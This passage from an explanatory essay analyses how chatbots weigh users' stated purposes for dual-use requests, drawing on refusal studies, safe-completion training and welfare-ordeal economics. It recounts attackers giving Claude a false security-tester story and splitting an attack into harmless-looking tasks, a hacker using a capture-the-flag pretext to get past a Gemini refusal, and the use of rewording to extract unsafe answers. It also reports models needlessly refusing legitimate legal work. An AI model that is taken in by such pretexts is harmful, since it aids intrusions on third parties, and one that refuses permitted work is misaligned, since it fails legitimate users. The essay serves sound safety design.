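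Zheng and colleagues used simulated users who follow scripts, so their results don't show how many attackers would give a false explanation or how many honest users would bother to give a true one. A real user might leave after the first refusal. The simulated users also volunteer their purpose after an unhelpful reply, so the study tests how models respond to an explanation without testing how people respond to being asked for one. The tested models are no longer the newest. OpenAI, for instance, had replaced GPT-5.4 as its flagship by July 2026.

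### Explanations that do little or backfire

A user's claim about themselves can make an assistant less helpful. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested four small open models of the kind a law office might run on its own computers to keep case files private. They added an opening sentence to each of 1,000 harmless prompts that sound alarming, on subjects such as violence and illegal activity. In one version the user claimed to be a defence lawyer, and in another to be legal counsel for a national supreme court. A third used a known trick for getting round safety rules, telling the model that the usual restrictions did not apply.

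Both legal claims significantly increased refusals in three of the models, Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus. The fourth, Qwen 3, hardly ever refused either way. The supreme-court claim generally led to more refusals than the lawyer claim, and with Gemma and Apertus both claims led to more refusals than the explicit attempt to switch off the restrictions. The effect also varied by language. The supreme-court claim raised Apertus's refusal rate from 2% to 32% on French prompts about violence, but only from 1% to 2% on the German versions.

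Kucherenko and colleagues then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real judgments by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. In English, Llama refused 19% of the paragraphs when the prompt included no claim and 69% when it included the supreme-court claim. Gemma and Qwen refused almost none either way. The researchers cite a similar finding in cybersecurity, where telling a model that the work was authorized made it refuse more.

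In the tracker example's terms, a claim like this lowers the share of honest users who pass. The tests don't show whether it also lowers the share of attackers who pass, because all the requests were harmless. The results may not apply to the much larger models behind popular chatbots, and one of the four models tested barely reacted to the claim.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, found a different pattern in five open models, most of them larger. They asked 50 harmless questions about safety, such as why people should never mix bleach and ammonia, either anonymously or as a patient, a physician or a pharmacology researcher. Claiming expertise did not reduce the number of answers with a safety warning. Stating an identity did affect answers to a separate set of medical questions, where any of the three made answers about 45% longer.

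These results may differ from the large gains in CarryOnBench because the users said different things. In CarryOnBench, simulated users explained why they wanted the particular information, in words that a language model had fitted to the conversation. The lawyers put the same sentence before every prompt, which gave their job title but not their reason for asking. An explanation that fits the request may well have more effect than a credential, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

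Stating an innocent purpose may also make little difference when the request itself describes the wrongdoing. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, used 1,080 requests for help with research misconduct, such as shortening a methods section so that it no longer mentions synthetic data. They had a model rewrite some of them, changing one feature at a time, and gave both versions to eight models.

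| Change to the request | Prompts | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal changed from misleading others to improving the document | 13 | 44.2% | 41% |
| Requester's personal motive added | 39 | 55% | 63% |
| Facts to be hidden spelled out | 32 | 49% | 65% |
| "Do this" changed to "is this acceptable?" | 32 | 52% | 88% |

Replacing a bad goal with a good one barely changed the refusal rate. However, the study used only 13 prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from 9.6 points fewer refusals to 5.8 points more, so a moderate effect in the attacker's favour remains possible. Consistent with such an effect, original requests that talked about improving the document got about 7 points fewer refusals than those with an openly misleading goal. Stating a personal motive made refusals more common, perhaps because admitting what one stands to gain from misconduct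 makes the misconduct harder to overlook.

The models identified 91% of the most disguised requests as misconduct when Meguimtsop and Acuna asked them directly, but refused only about a third when asked to do the work. An attacker with a request like this may therefore not need a cover story. A stated purpose could matter more for the tracker request, which isn't wrong in itself.

### Telling a model to ask

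A developer might hope that instructing a model to ask about unclear requests would make it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But how often a model refuses depends both on how well it tells them apart and on how readily it refuses in general. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* separates the two using signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to distinguish how well people tell two things apart from how ready they are to say yes.

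Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. Discriminability, d′, is z(H) − z(F), where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. A model that refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones has a d′ of 2. If new instructions raise those shares to 93% and 31%, the model refuses more unsafe requests, but d′ is still 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2. The model has become readier to refuse but no better at telling the requests apart. The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures that readiness separately. Here it falls from 0 to −0.5, and lower values mean that the model refuses more readily.

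The experiment gave 13 models eight kinds of standing instruction, including one to ask a clarifying question when intent was unclear. The kind of instruction affected models' readiness to refuse much more than their ability to tell requests apart (discriminability). On a scale from 0 to 1, its effect size was 0.29 for readiness and 0.08 for discriminability, whereas the choice of model had an effect size of 0.91 for discriminability. More detailed instructions made models readier to refuse but did not reliably improve discriminability.

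Instructions to clarify raised the share of clarifying replies to 47%, from 32% under the other instructions. Average d′ was slightly lower with these instructions (2.28) than with instructions to answer directly (2.46). But the analysis counts a clarifying question as a failure to refuse, so a model that asks about a harmful request looks worse at telling requests apart, even if it would have refused after hearing the reply. The experiment stops at the model's first response, so it can't show whether the user's answer would have helped.

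There is little evidence on the strongest models. Ten open models responded to 850 requests under each instruction, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to only 28 to 30 each, so a single reply could shift a model's rates by several percentage points. The labels are also imperfect. A small language model sorted the responses into types, and a human who checked 105 of them agreed with the model's label on 72.

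Some instructions do seem to help models tell misconduct requests from legitimate ones. Meguimtsop and Acuna told their eight models to state whether a request would facilitate misconduct before responding to it. Refusals of misconduct requests rose from 58% to 87%, while refusals of legitimate research requests rose from 2% to 6%. Treating the averages as if they came from a single model, d′ rises from about 2.3 to 2.7, so the models became better at distinguishing the two kinds of request as well as more likely to refuse. The likelihood ratio for getting help, comparing misconduct requests with legitimate ones, fell from 0.43 (0.42/0.98) to 0.14 (0.13/0.94).

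That ratio is far better than would be expected from a stated purpose, which anyone can make up, and the models achieved it without asking the user anything. But the legitimate requests in that test were worded differently from the misconduct requests, so the models could use the wording to tell them apart. When a stalker and a frightened driver send the same sentence about trackers, a closer reading won't reveal which of them wrote it.

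### False purposes in real attacks

Attackers have lied to AI systems about what they are doing. In *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude's coding tool to try to break into about 30 organizations and succeeded in a few cases. The hackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm and doing defensive testing, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

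The group's false claim to be security testers was plausible because real testers probe networks in the same way and ask for the same help. The claim delayed detection, but Anthropic reports that the group's sustained activity over many requests eventually exposed it. The company then closed the accounts and warned the affected organizations.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported another case the same month in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). A hacker linked to China asked Gemini, Google's model, to find weaknesses in a system the hacker had already broken into, and Gemini refused. The hacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a common training exercise in which people break into practice systems, and Gemini gave information that could help with the attack.

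Companies find such cases by investigating suspicious accounts, so the reports don't show how often a false purpose fails or how many attackers give up when a model refuses. They do show that the learning described earlier happens in practice. After the contest story worked once, the hacker reused it in later requests for help with phishing and breaking into other systems.

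## Fitting the answer to the stated purpose

The hacker got help that Gemini had just refused by telling it a story about a capture-the-flag contest. A stated purpose can also determine which of several answers a user gets. If each answer is written for one purpose and is of little use for others, a user who lies gets an answer that doesn't help much with their real purpose.

Fitting the answer to the stated purpose brings a statement that takes no effort to make about as close as it can come to true screening. The insurer's deductible sorted drivers because it was a worse deal for a risky driver than for a safe one. Answers about trackers can also be more useful to some people than to others, because a frightened driver, a fleet manager and a stalker need different things from them.

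### Two answers about trackers

This example uses the same 1,000 people as before, made up of 930 frightened drivers, 50 fleet managers and 20 stalkers. Suppose the chatbot writes a guide to finding a hidden tracker, covering where to look, how to have a mechanic search the car and whom to tell about a device. The guide is worth 0.9 to each frightened driver, slightly less than the full answer. It can also help stalkers, because the places to look for a tracker are also places to hide one. Suppose each stalker does 10 units of harm with the guide, compared with 100 for the full answer. If all 20 stalkers claim to be frightened and get the guide, the score is 837 − 200 = 637.

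Even if every honest user passes, a question that unlocks the full answer scores higher than the guide's 637 only when fewer than about 17% of stalkers get through. The guide scores 637 however many stalkers lie, so nobody has to estimate how many will, and the laboratory experiments could not show that. Someone still has to estimate how much harm the guide's text could do, but that is easier to investigate because experts can read the text. The estimate also has room for error, since the guide is worth giving until the harm reaches about 42 units per stalker.

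The guide doesn't help the 50 fleet managers. Suppose the chatbot also gives installation instructions, worth 1 unit to each manager, to anyone who claims to manage a fleet. Every stalker prefers the instructions to the guide, and the claim takes one sentence, so all 20 make it. The managers gain 50 units, but the stalkers now do 2,000 units of harm. The score falls from 637 to −1,113, which is lower than if the chatbot had given everyone the full answer.

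Now suppose the answer for managers instead covers what a company needs: how to choose a tracking system that a supplier fits and maintains, notify the drivers and get their consent. This answer is worth 0.8 to a manager. It is less useful to a stalker than the guide because it only covers tracking that the driver knows about, so stalkers still claim to be frightened.

| Answers on offer | Stalkers choose | Score |
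|---|---|---|
| Guide to finding trackers | The guide | 837 − 200 = 637 |
| Guide, plus installation instructions for "fleet managers" | The instructions | 837 + 50 − 2,000 = −1,113 |
| Guide, plus advice on company systems, notice and consent | The guide | 837 + 40 − 200 = 677 |

The condition for this to work is that every response people can reach with a free statement must be worth giving even if all the attackers choose it. To write it out, suppose that H₁ honest users get response 1 and value it at v₁ each, H₂ get response 2 and value it at v₂, and so on. Let d be the harm that one attacker does with a given response, and A the number of attackers. If the attackers all pick the most harmful response on offer, then

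score = H₁v₁ + H₂v₂ + … − A × (the largest d on the list).

The benefits of the responses add up, but the harm depends only on the worst one. A developer can add any number of answers that are milder than the guide without increasing the harm, but one careless addition can cancel the value of all the others. The advice for managers is worth 40 units in total, so it would be worth adding even if it raised the harm from each of the 20 stalkers by up to 2 units, from 10 to 12, but the installation instructions raise that harm by 90 units.

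A response is "worth giving" here if including it on the list is better than leaving it off. If the chatbot offered only the advice for managers, and that advice did 5 units of harm through each stalker, the advice would score 40 − 100 = −60. It belongs on the list only because the list already includes the guide, which is more useful to a stalker.

Anthropic gives Claude similar guidance. Claude can withhold some content even from people who are probably legitimate, and it can help with other tasks even when most of the people asking mean harm, because the harm they could do is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. For that to apply in the tracker example, an attacker would have to do less harm with the answer than the good an honest user gets from it.

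### What the question adds

The chatbot could have given the guide to all 1,000 people without asking their purpose, for the same score of 637. The stalkers get the guide either way. Asking adds only the 40 units that go to the fleet managers, so the question is useful for telling honest users apart. Those users have no reason to lie, because a frightened driver has no use for advice on company systems and a manager has no use for the guide.

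Asking first can still do more harm than good. If 45 of the 930 frightened drivers give up when the chatbot questions them, they lose 40.5 units, slightly more than the managers gain. The chatbot can avoid this by giving the guide at once and offering the other answer to anyone who runs vehicles for a company. It could also put both answers in one reply, since both are fit for anyone to read, but that gets unwieldy when a request has ten plausible purposes.

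### Training a model to limit its own answers

Developers cannot write these answers by hand for every request, so the model has to work out what to leave out. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. OpenAI had trained earlier models to judge from the request whether the user meant harm, then either comply in full or refuse.

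The researchers illustrate the problem with two requests for the same calculation about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. One reads like an engineering exercise, and the other asks bluntly how to do it. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the first in full, with a list of components, and refused the second. GPT-5 declined to give the numbers even for the first. It referred the user to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

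The training has two stages. First, a reasoning model receives a request together with OpenAI's written safety policy on the subject, and chooses one of three kinds of reply. It answers directly if the request is harmless. If the subject is restricted but not banned, it gives a safe completion, which stays general and leaves out operational detail. If it can't safely help with any part of the request, it refuses and suggests something else. A second model, which also has the policy, discards unsafe examples. The model in training then learns to produce the same reasoning and reply from the request alone.

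The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and learns from the scores they get. One grader marks each reply for safety, *s*, and another for helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

With invented marks, a full answer to the tracker request might get *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.1. The guide might get 0.8 and 1, for 0.8, but a version that includes some installation advice might get 0.9 and 0.5, for 0.45. Because the marks multiply, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a serious violation, and a safe but unhelpful reply gets almost no reward. The helpfulness mark also counts indirect help, such as a good alternative, so the model has an incentive to offer something even when it must withhold what the user asked for.

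This approach shifts the focus from the user's intent to the model's output. OpenAI made the same shift in its policy on illegal behaviour, which used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing and now depends on whether the reply would make harm materially easier. Under the new policy, for example, a model can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods.

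A stated purpose still matters when it is harmful, as with the user who announced that they were building a bomb. Attackers gain by claiming a good purpose, but hardly anyone gains by claiming a bad one, so an admission of harmful intent is much better evidence than a claim of good intent.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on two pairs of models. The first pair shared the same design and training data and differed only in the kind of safety training. In that pair, safe completion made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left replies to other prompts about as safe. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, an automatic grader rated GPT-5 Thinking safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones.

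Human reviewers then compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Pair | Safe replies, refusal training | Safe replies, safe completion | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched models | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The last two columns don't add up to 100% because reviewers could also call two replies equally helpful. The matched models are the cleaner test, and there safety improved by only 3 points. The new training mainly made replies more helpful at about the same level of safety.

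It also made the remaining unsafe replies less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, graders judged 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies to be of moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. OpenAI ran all these tests on its own models, and the automatic safety grader applied the company's own content policy, so the human ratings are probably stronger evidence.

OpenAI still relies on the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the share of safe completions as its main measure on difficult prompts and also checks for needless refusals. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 on both.

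### Vague answers and safer tasks

Outside evidence comes from *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models from several developers on 115 sets of prompts. Each set covers one task and has a clearly harmless version, an openly malicious version, an ambiguous dual-use version and four paraphrases of the dual-use version, for 805 prompts in all. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them and later graded the models' replies. Four human annotators agreed that nearly all the prompts showed the intended purpose.

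The main score, utility, is a reply's helpfulness from 0 to 1 if the reply is safe, and 0 if it isn't. The average over all 20 models was 0.42, and the best model, GPT-5.4, reached 0.56. No model could get close to 1, because there is little safe help to give on a malicious request. The average was 0.48 on the dual-use prompts alone.

Most of the loss on dual-use prompts came from unsafe replies, not unhelpful ones. When a model replied safely to both the harmless and the dual-use version of a task, its utility was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use version. The safe answer is therefore often nearly as useful as the full one, as with the guide that is worth 0.9 to a frightened driver. However, the 0.04 figure covers only the sets that the models handled well, and a safe answer to the others may be harder to write.

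Uppaal and colleagues also sorted replies to the dual-use prompts by the kind of answer the model gave. Refusals were too rare to include.

| Kind of answer | Share of replies | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer on the original topic | 22.01% | 58.14% |
| Concrete answer to a reframed, safer task | 54.18% | 18.65% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 21.60% | 52.06% |

The high-level answers were unsafe slightly more often than the direct ones, even though they left out the practical detail. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that an abstract answer can still reveal how something works or where its weak points are. An overview of how people hide trackers, without any instructions for fitting them, would still give a stalker ideas, and it wouldn't help a frightened driver search the car. The guide to finding trackers is safer and more useful because it answers a different question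 in concrete detail.

The models chose how to answer each prompt, so the table can't show that reframing caused the difference. They may have given high-level answers mainly to the requests that were hardest to answer safely. The automatic grader was also more lenient than human annotators, who rated the harm in dual-use replies about 0.7 points higher on average on a 0-to-3 scale in a check on 120 prompts. The real unsafe rates may therefore be higher than those in the table.

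Partial answers vary just as much in biology. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that nine of 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use biology prompts and partly answered at least a tenth. Those partial answers ranged from complete laboratory procedures with a disclaimer to discussions of a harmless related topic, and a developer who counts only refusals can't tell these apart.

An attacker can also reword a request until one version works. Given five wordings of the same dual-use prompt, the models answered all five safely 53% of the time, none safely 21% of the time, and only some safely 25% of the time. Someone who tried all five would therefore get at least one unsafe answer in about 47% of cases. In the tracker example, the 10 units of harm should therefore describe the worst reply a stalker can get by rewording the request, which may be much worse than the reply the developer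 had in mind.

Uppaal and colleagues asked each model what kind of reply would be appropriate for the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely. Some models mostly chose an unrestricted answer, so they had not recognized the risk. GPT-5.4 more often recognized that it should withhold something, although it had not done so in its original answers.

The researchers would ideally have a model help in full when a request's wording shows a harmless purpose. But a stalker can copy that wording, so full help is safe only if the answer would be worth giving even with stalkers among the people asking for it.

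### Judging the request instead of the reason

If every answer has to be suitable for any user, a developer might ignore stated purposes and look only at what the user is asking for. Linder, Segal and colleagues at Irregular (2026) argue for this approach to cybersecurity in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They compare two requests, identical except for their opening words, to search a cloud account for files that seem to contain passwords, download them and erase the activity logs. Three leading models refused one request and carried out the other.

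Their alternative is to rate a request on five properties:

- how much of an attack the model would be carrying out;
- how much damage that attack could do;
- how much expertise it would otherwise take;
- how much the reply would help someone defend a system;
- how often legitimate users make such a request.

Cybersecurity experts rated sample prompts while ignoring any stated purpose. They judged that the cloud request would carry out core steps of a theft, that it could do moderate damage, that it had little defensive value and that legitimate users would rarely make it. One example policy allows only low-risk requests with at least moderate defensive value, so it would refuse this request whatever purpose the user stated. In *Same Request, Different Outcome*, Irregular warns that a policy this strict would probably also block many useful defensive requests.

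The ratings can distinguish requests that look alike. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for help making a program start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a brand of network equipment. Three standard catalogues of hacking techniques put both in the same category. The experts rated the Windows request as common, simple and low-risk, and the network one as unusual, difficult and riskier, partly because an intrusion on network equipment is harder to detect.

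The five properties correspond to quantities in the tracker example. These are the harm one attacker does, minus what they could manage unaided, and the good the answer does for each honest user, multiplied by the number of honest users. The properties don't include the number of attackers. Linder and colleagues suggest it as a possible addition, and note that the ratio of harmful to legitimate use may matter more than legitimate use alone. In the tracker example, the number of attackers determines whether the full answer is worth giving to everyone, since it is with nine stalkers but not with 20.

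The argument for ignoring a claimed good purpose is strong, but it doesn't apply when a user admits a bad one. Linder and colleagues describe one version of the cloud request as having an openly malicious introduction. The models were right to refuse that version, but wrong to do the same job for a user who left the introduction out. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who says they want to kill their sister with it. Claude can then stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if the user claims to have been joking.

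A stated purpose also helps an assistant choose between acceptable answers, as with the fleet manager and the frightened driver. A developer can therefore use the content of the request to limit what anyone gets, and the stated purpose to choose an answer within that limit. For example, OpenAI's public release of GPT-6 Astra reviews code for security flaws and writes patches, but refuses to write working demonstrations of an attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A criminal who poses as a defender can get help fixing a flaw, though knowing that the flaw exists is also useful to them.

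### When both sides need the same text

Tailoring works for trackers because most of what helps a frightened driver is not what helps a stalker most. A full answer does 1 unit of good for a driver and 100 units of harm through a stalker. The guide alone accounts for 0.9 of that good and 10 of that harm. The rest of the full answer, about fitting and hiding a tracker, accounts for the other 0.1 and 90. Adding it for everyone would do 93 more units of good for the drivers and 50 for the fleet managers, but 1,800 more units of harm through the stalkers.

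For some requests there is no such division. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. A tester needs a working attack, as a criminal does, so any version of the answer that is useless to the criminal is also useless to the tester.

Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Fable 5, where separate AI systems called classifiers detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories by what they offer attackers and defenders: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and harmless uses such as fixing known flaws. The high-risk category includes penetration testing and writing exploits. Anthropic acknowledges that the legitimate cases in this category differ from the harmful ones only in who is doing the work and who authorized it. It expects to block them all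 until it has better ways of limiting access to trustworthy users. It also blocks many low-risk requests as a safety margin.

Some requests are acceptable even though legitimate users and attackers need the same answer, because the answer adds little to what an attacker already has. Anthropic applies this reasoning to searching software for flaws. It aims to let Fable 5 find flaws that other widely available models can also find, and to stop it from finding those they can't. Anthropic also thinks it is probably fine for Claude to tell people which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, because the information is easy to find and useful for safety, but that Claude should be more hesitant to give step-by-step instructions for making a dangerous gas.

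Another way to limit an answer is to have a weaker model write it. OpenAI reported that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and acknowledged that this could hinder harmless users. Those users can easily retry the same prompt on a less capable model. An attacker can too, but gets only what that model can provide.

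If none of this is enough, a statement of purpose that anyone can make can't justify giving the answer to some people and not to others. A fleet manager who really needs the installation instructions would have to offer some proof.

### Collecting answers

The score of 677 assumes that each stalker gets only one answer. But a stalker can claim to be frightened in one conversation and to manage a fleet in the next. This makes no difference if the advice for managers contains nothing useful to a stalker that isn't in the guide. But suppose the advice includes which devices run for months without charging, and this raises the harm from each stalker from 10 units to 13. The score is then 877 − 260 = 617, which is worse than offering the guide alone.

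Adding more purposes makes the problem worse. Someone who wants to protect their own car from theft would like to know where a thief won't look, and a stalker would like the same information about a victim. The answer for that owner might seem harmless compared with the full instructions, but a stalker who also has the guide and the advice for managers may have most of what those instructions contain. The last term in the formula therefore has to be the harm that all the responses allow together, instead of the largest harm that any one of them allows. This can be more than the sum of the separate harms, because one response may supply the detail that makes the others usable.

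Irregular gives the example of a port scanner, a program that looks for ways into a computer. It is little more than a script that counts through numbers and some code that connects to a given port, and a request for either part looks innocent. The espionage group that posed as security testers split its attack into small tasks in the same way. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is vulnerable to this because it rates one prompt at a time. They say developers also need controls that consider a series of requests together.

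OpenAI has a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations, and it tests Astra on difficult exchanges in which no single message reveals the user's intent. The safeguard should help against someone who collects answers under one account, but it can't do much about a stalker who opens a second account or asks another company's chatbot the second question.

The developer can also reduce how much a user gains by collecting both answers. The advice for managers could cover only how to choose a supplier, what to tell the drivers and how to record their consent, leaving every technical matter to the supplier who installs the system. This would make the advice slightly less useful to managers, but a stalker who read both answers would learn hardly anything that wasn't in the guide.

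## Follow-up questions and the cost of effort

When attackers and honest users need the same text, a chatbot can make the answer harder to get, since rewriting it can't make it safe. If a user says they fear that someone is tracking them, the chatbot might ask what car they drive, when they became suspicious and where they have already looked. A frightened driver can answer from memory, while a stalker has to make something up. The hope is that this extra work deters most stalkers but few drivers.

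### What a burden has to do

Economists call a burden an ordeal when it has no use in itself but people must bear it to get something they want. Eyal and Herlitz give long waits, travel and form-filling in healthcare as examples. The term comes from *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982), a paper on welfare payments. Suppose a payment adds 100 units to a poor applicant's welfare and 10 to a richer one's, and applying takes 11 from each. The poor applicant still gains 89, while the richer one would lose 1 and so doesn't apply. The ordeal wastes 11 units of the poor applicant's welfare, but it keeps the money from going to someone who hardly needs it.

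For a chatbot, it is easiest to count in minutes. Let w be the longest that someone would work for the answer and c the work that the questions demand. The questions sort people if

- for honest users, c < w;
- for attackers, c > w.

If the questions take everyone equally long, both conditions can hold only when honest users want the answer more than attackers do. That is plausible for welfare, because money matters more to the poor, but much less plausible for trackers. Someone planning to follow another person will probably put up with more questions than a driver with a vague worry. The 100 units of harm in the running example fall on the victim, so they don't measure how much the stalker wants the answer.

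Suppose that 300 of the 980 honest users would spend up to 3 minutes answering questions, 400 up to 15 minutes and 280 up to an hour. Of the 20 stalkers, 5 would spend up to 3 minutes, 5 up to 15 minutes and 10 up to an hour. Everyone who answers all the questions gets the full answer.

| Minutes of questions | Honest users who finish | Stalkers who finish | Stalkers' share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
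| 0 | 980 | 20 | 2.0% | −1,020 |
| 5 | 680 | 15 | 2.2% | −820 |
| 20 | 280 | 10 | 3.4% | −720 |

The questions stop some stalkers, but they stop honest users faster. The score improves only because fewer people get an answer, and refusing everyone still scores 0. The score also doesn't count the time honest users spend on them.

A burden can also work by weighing more heavily on impostors. Nichols and Zeckhauser give an example in which the government sees only income, so a high earner could work less and claim a benefit meant for a low earner. If the low earner works as much as they like and earns 4.375, the benefit can't go above 1.25 without tempting the high earner to pretend. If the government pays only people who earn 3.6 or less, the benefit can rise to 1.575, and the low earner ends up better off despite the income limit. The low earner gives up little because 3.6 is close to what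 they would have chosen to earn, while the high earner normally earns more than 10 and would have to give up far more.

A chatbot would need a question that takes honest users almost no effort to answer but is hard for attackers. Asking what car the user drives might improve the chatbot's answer, but a stalker could reply just as easily, because they know the victim's car and can describe it as their own. Much of a frightened driver's story is also about things the stalker has seen or done, so the stalker has less to invent than it might seem.

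### Burdens on people applying for benefits

Researchers have tested ordeals mostly on government benefits, and the results point both ways.

The most favourable evidence comes from Indonesia. In *Self-Targeting*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2014) worked with the government on a programme to pay roughly the poorest 5% of households about $130 a year for up to six years. In 200 villages, officials listed likely households, interviewed them at home and enrolled those who passed an assets test, which covered things like house size and motorbike ownership. In another 200 villages, households had to travel to a registration site and queue to take the same test. Officials then checked many of those who passed by visiting their homes.

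Applying cost a household about $1.70 in time and travel, and poorer households were much more likely to do it. In the villages where people had to apply, 61% of households at the 5th percentile of consumption did so, compared with 39% in the middle and 10% at the 95th percentile. Recipients in these villages consumed 21% less than recipients in villages where officials chose whom to interview, and 18% to 19% less in a larger follow-up sample. Among the very poorest households, 16% received benefits where people had to apply, compared with 7% where officials chose whom to interview.

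Alatas and colleagues conclude that the sorting came mainly from richer households expecting to fail the test. A household in the middle of the range had only a 3.6% chance of passing, so many didn't make even a small effort to take it. People go ahead if p × w > c, where p is their chance of success, w is the effort they would spend on a sure success, and c is the effort required. If the questions take 5 minutes, a stalker who would spend an hour on a sure answer gives up only when p falls below 5/60, or about 8%. A stalker with a story that works nearly every time has no reason to stop. The result in Indonesia depended on a test that was hard to fake, and a chatbot that accepts every reply has no such test.

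The same study also suggests that screening works better when people don't know exactly what the test measures. In the model that best fitted the data, about half of households understood which belongings counted, and the other half judged their chances from their overall standard of living. If everyone had understood the test, the richer households that applied would have been those most likely to wrongly pass it. An attacker who has learned which replies a chatbot accepts is in much the same position as those households.

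Alatas and colleagues also tested a harder ordeal by randomly placing some registration sites close to people's homes and others about 1.6 kilometres further away. The closer sites drew about 15% more applicants. The researchers found no sign that distance changed the mix of rich and poor, but their estimate was imprecise. If a chatbot's extra questions work like the extra distance, they won't help separate honest users from stalkers. A burden that drives away 20% of each group multiplies every score by 0.8. The score for the full answer goes from −1,020 to −816, which is still worse than refusing, and the score for the guide to finding trackers falls from 637 to 510.

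The evidence from American disability benefits is less favorable to ordeals. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied the effects of the Social Security Administration closing local offices that helped people apply. The offices played no part in the medical decision, so a closing made applying harder without changing who qualified. The study compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later.

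After the closings, applications fell by 10% and the number of people who ended up receiving benefits fell by 16%. The share of applicants who qualified therefore fell by about 7% (0.84/0.90 is 0.93), whereas it would have risen if the burden had mainly put off people who didn't qualify. The closings most discouraged people with little education and low earnings. They also discouraged people with moderately severe conditions more than those with the most severe ones, so whether the closings did more good than harm depends partly on whom the programme is for. Deshpande and Li find that the good outweighed the harm under the strictest definition, in which only the most severely disabled deserve benefits.

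The wait at neighbouring offices rose by only about 5 minutes and the drive by about 10, yet the people who gave up applying behaved as if their time was worth $100 an hour. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to busier neighbouring offices, 4% to the longer drive and the rest to other difficulties of switching offices.

They also point out that the theory of ordeals can reverse when the burden is mental effort instead of time. An hour in a queue costs a well-paid person more in lost wages, but a complicated form is a greater burden for someone who finds forms difficult. Explaining a purpose in writing is more like filling in a form than waiting in a queue.

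Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, tested the opposite change, making it easier to apply. Their experiment covered about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food stamps but didn't receive them. A third got a letter saying they probably qualified, another third got the letter and help over the phone with the application, and the rest got neither. Nine months later, 6% of those who got neither had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only the letter and 18% of those who got both.

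The people who enrolled because of the letters and the help were less needy than those who had enrolled unaided. They had higher incomes, were less often ill and were more likely to have English as their main language. This fits the theory, since the burden had been keeping out people who needed the benefit less. But about 70% of the people who got a letter never called, and they looked needier than those who did. The burden of applying can't explain why they didn't call to ask. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo think that the needier people are, the more they underestimate what they would gain.

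In all three studies, everyone wants the same money, and the wrong applicants are better off and lose little by not applying. None of the studies included anyone like a stalker, who may want the answer more than anyone else. They are a better guide to how honest users will respond. Small obstacles put off many people, often those who find obstacles hardest.

### One story, many requests

A lie has two costs. The attacker has to prepare a story once, and then has to answer the chatbot's questions every time. If the story takes F minutes to prepare and serves for n requests, and the replies take m minutes on each occasion, the attacker's cost per request is

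F/n + m.

An honest user has nothing to prepare and pays only m. Suppose that preparing takes 30 minutes and replying takes 4.

| Requests using the same story | Attacker's minutes per request | Honest user's minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 | 4 |
| 300 | 4.1 | 4 |

At 30 requests, the attacker spends 5 minutes on each answer, one minute more than an honest user. Someone willing to spend an hour on an answer won't be deterred by the difference, but a curious honest user willing to spend only 3 minutes will give up before getting one.

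The chatbot can ask more questions, but this raises m for everyone. To stop an attacker willing to spend an hour per use, it would have to make every user spend more than 59 minutes replying if the attacker uses the story 30 times, or more than 30 minutes if the attacker uses it once. In general, the questions can stop the attacker without driving away honest users only if the attacker's limit minus F/n is less than the honest user's limit, and F/n shrinks each time the attacker reuses the story.

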